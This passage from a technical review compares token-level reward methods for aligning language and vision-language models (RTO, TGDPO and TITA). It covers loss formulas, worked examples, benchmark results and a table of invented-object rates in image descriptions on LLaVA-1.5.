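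The last row keeps the token rewards but subtracts their sum at the end, so the total equals $R$. This barely changes the results, so DPO's token scores helped mainly by estimating how each token changes the expected reward, which PPO's value model would otherwise have to learn. A better score for the whole response doesn't explain RTO's lead, because ordinary PPO used a larger reward model (8 billion parameters against RTO's 1 billion).

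RTO also matched PPO's final AlpacaEval performance with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner must try, but their proof assumes the learner is given the true token rewards, which RTO has to estimate from preferences between whole responses. These benchmarks measure general answer quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether RTO reduces hallucination.

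### TGDPO: token weights inside DPO

Zhu and colleagues use the same token scores without reinforcement learning. They train one model with DPO and then train another with weighted tokens. If $\hat r_t$ is the token's score from the earlier model and $\rho_t$ is the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model, the TGDPO loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t \in y_w}(1+\alpha \hat r_t)\,\rho_t \;-\; \beta\sum_{t \in y_l}(1-\alpha \hat r_t)\,\rho_t\Big)\Big]$$

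Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and a rejected description mentions the invented dog, which scores −0.4, and the real tree, which scores +0.4. Their weights are then 1.2 and 0.8, so training lowers the probability of "dog" more strongly but still lowers that of "tree". The paper says that good tokens like "tree" in rejected responses become more likely, but the loss doesn't directly cause this while the weights are positive.

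The derivation also drops a normalising term, as FDPO's does. This can change which policy is best for the whole dataset, because training averages over many comparisons and the term differs between them, so dropping it changes how much each one counts. Zhu and colleagues justify the omission only for a single comparison, by showing that the term doesn't affect which policy best explains it.

TGDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in most tests. Across three models and four training settings, its win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations, it did better than DPO in three settings and worse in one, where it scored 45.0% and DPO scored 46.3%. These AlpacaEval figures, unlike RTO's, don't correct for response length. TGDPO also still performed well after its loss had converged, which would make it easier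 to use than DPO.

It is less clear that the weights help by identifying the right tokens. TGDPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 43.9% with token scores from a DPO model whose own win rate was 41.7%, and 42.8% with scores from a weaker DPO model at 34.8%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this small drop as robustness. It could also occur if the exact scores mattered little and the weights helped by changing the size of the updates. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would distinguish these explanations.

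### TITA: guiding a policy as it writes

A token-level scorer can also guide a policy without changing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, do this with TITA, whose reward model $\pi_r$ is a 1.5-billion-parameter vision-language model. At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token, and the system combines them:

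$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y_t \mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\,\pi_r(y_t \mid s_t)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the policy gives "dog" 50% and "bag" 30%, while the reward model gives them 10% and 40%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best setting in the paper, the products are 0.13 for "dog" and 0.17 for "bag", so the guided policy writes "bag". This method can prevent the false word before later text builds on it, whereas best-of-n sampling can choose only among finished descriptions.

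TITA trains its reward model on preference pairs that need no human labels. The policy describes an image and several altered copies of it, then merges the descriptions of the copies into one answer. The merged answer is the preferred response, and the description of the original image is the rejected one. The reward model learns from these pairs with a DPO loss that has no reference model, so a developer can use it with different policies. If a policy uses another vocabulary, TITA translates the reward model's most likely tokens.

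The next table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The last column gives the share of descriptions with an invented object.

| Method | What it trains | Training time | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.8% |
| Fact-RLHF | Policy, with a reward model and PPO | 16.4 hours | 38.7% |
| CSR | Policy, with DPO | 6.8 hours | 21.0% |
| SeVa | Policy, with DPO | 7.5 hours | 20.5% |
| Critic-V | A critic of whole responses | 2.9 hours | 26.8% |
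| TITA | Small token-level reward model | 0.4 hours | 20.3% |

TITA matched the two DPO methods on hallucination with much less training. The 0.4 hours cover only reward model training, so they presumably exclude the time spent generating the pairs. The methods also use different data, so the table is not a clean comparison of PPO, DPO and guidance.

Guidance adds little computation during generation because each token requires just one additional pass through a small model. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it raised the generation time from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds and lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 37.1% to 10.5%. Critic-V took 7.9 seconds and lowered the share to 18.1%.

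Part of TITA's benefit could come from combining two vision-language models, since they may hallucinate different objects. Guiding LLaVA with the small model before its preference training would have tested this, but the main ablations only vary $\lambda$ and how the pairs are constructed. The main results also don't include coverage or length. The merged answers contain details from several descriptions, so a policy guided towards them might produce longer descriptions. If its descriptions became shorter instead, that would explain some of the fall in hallucination.
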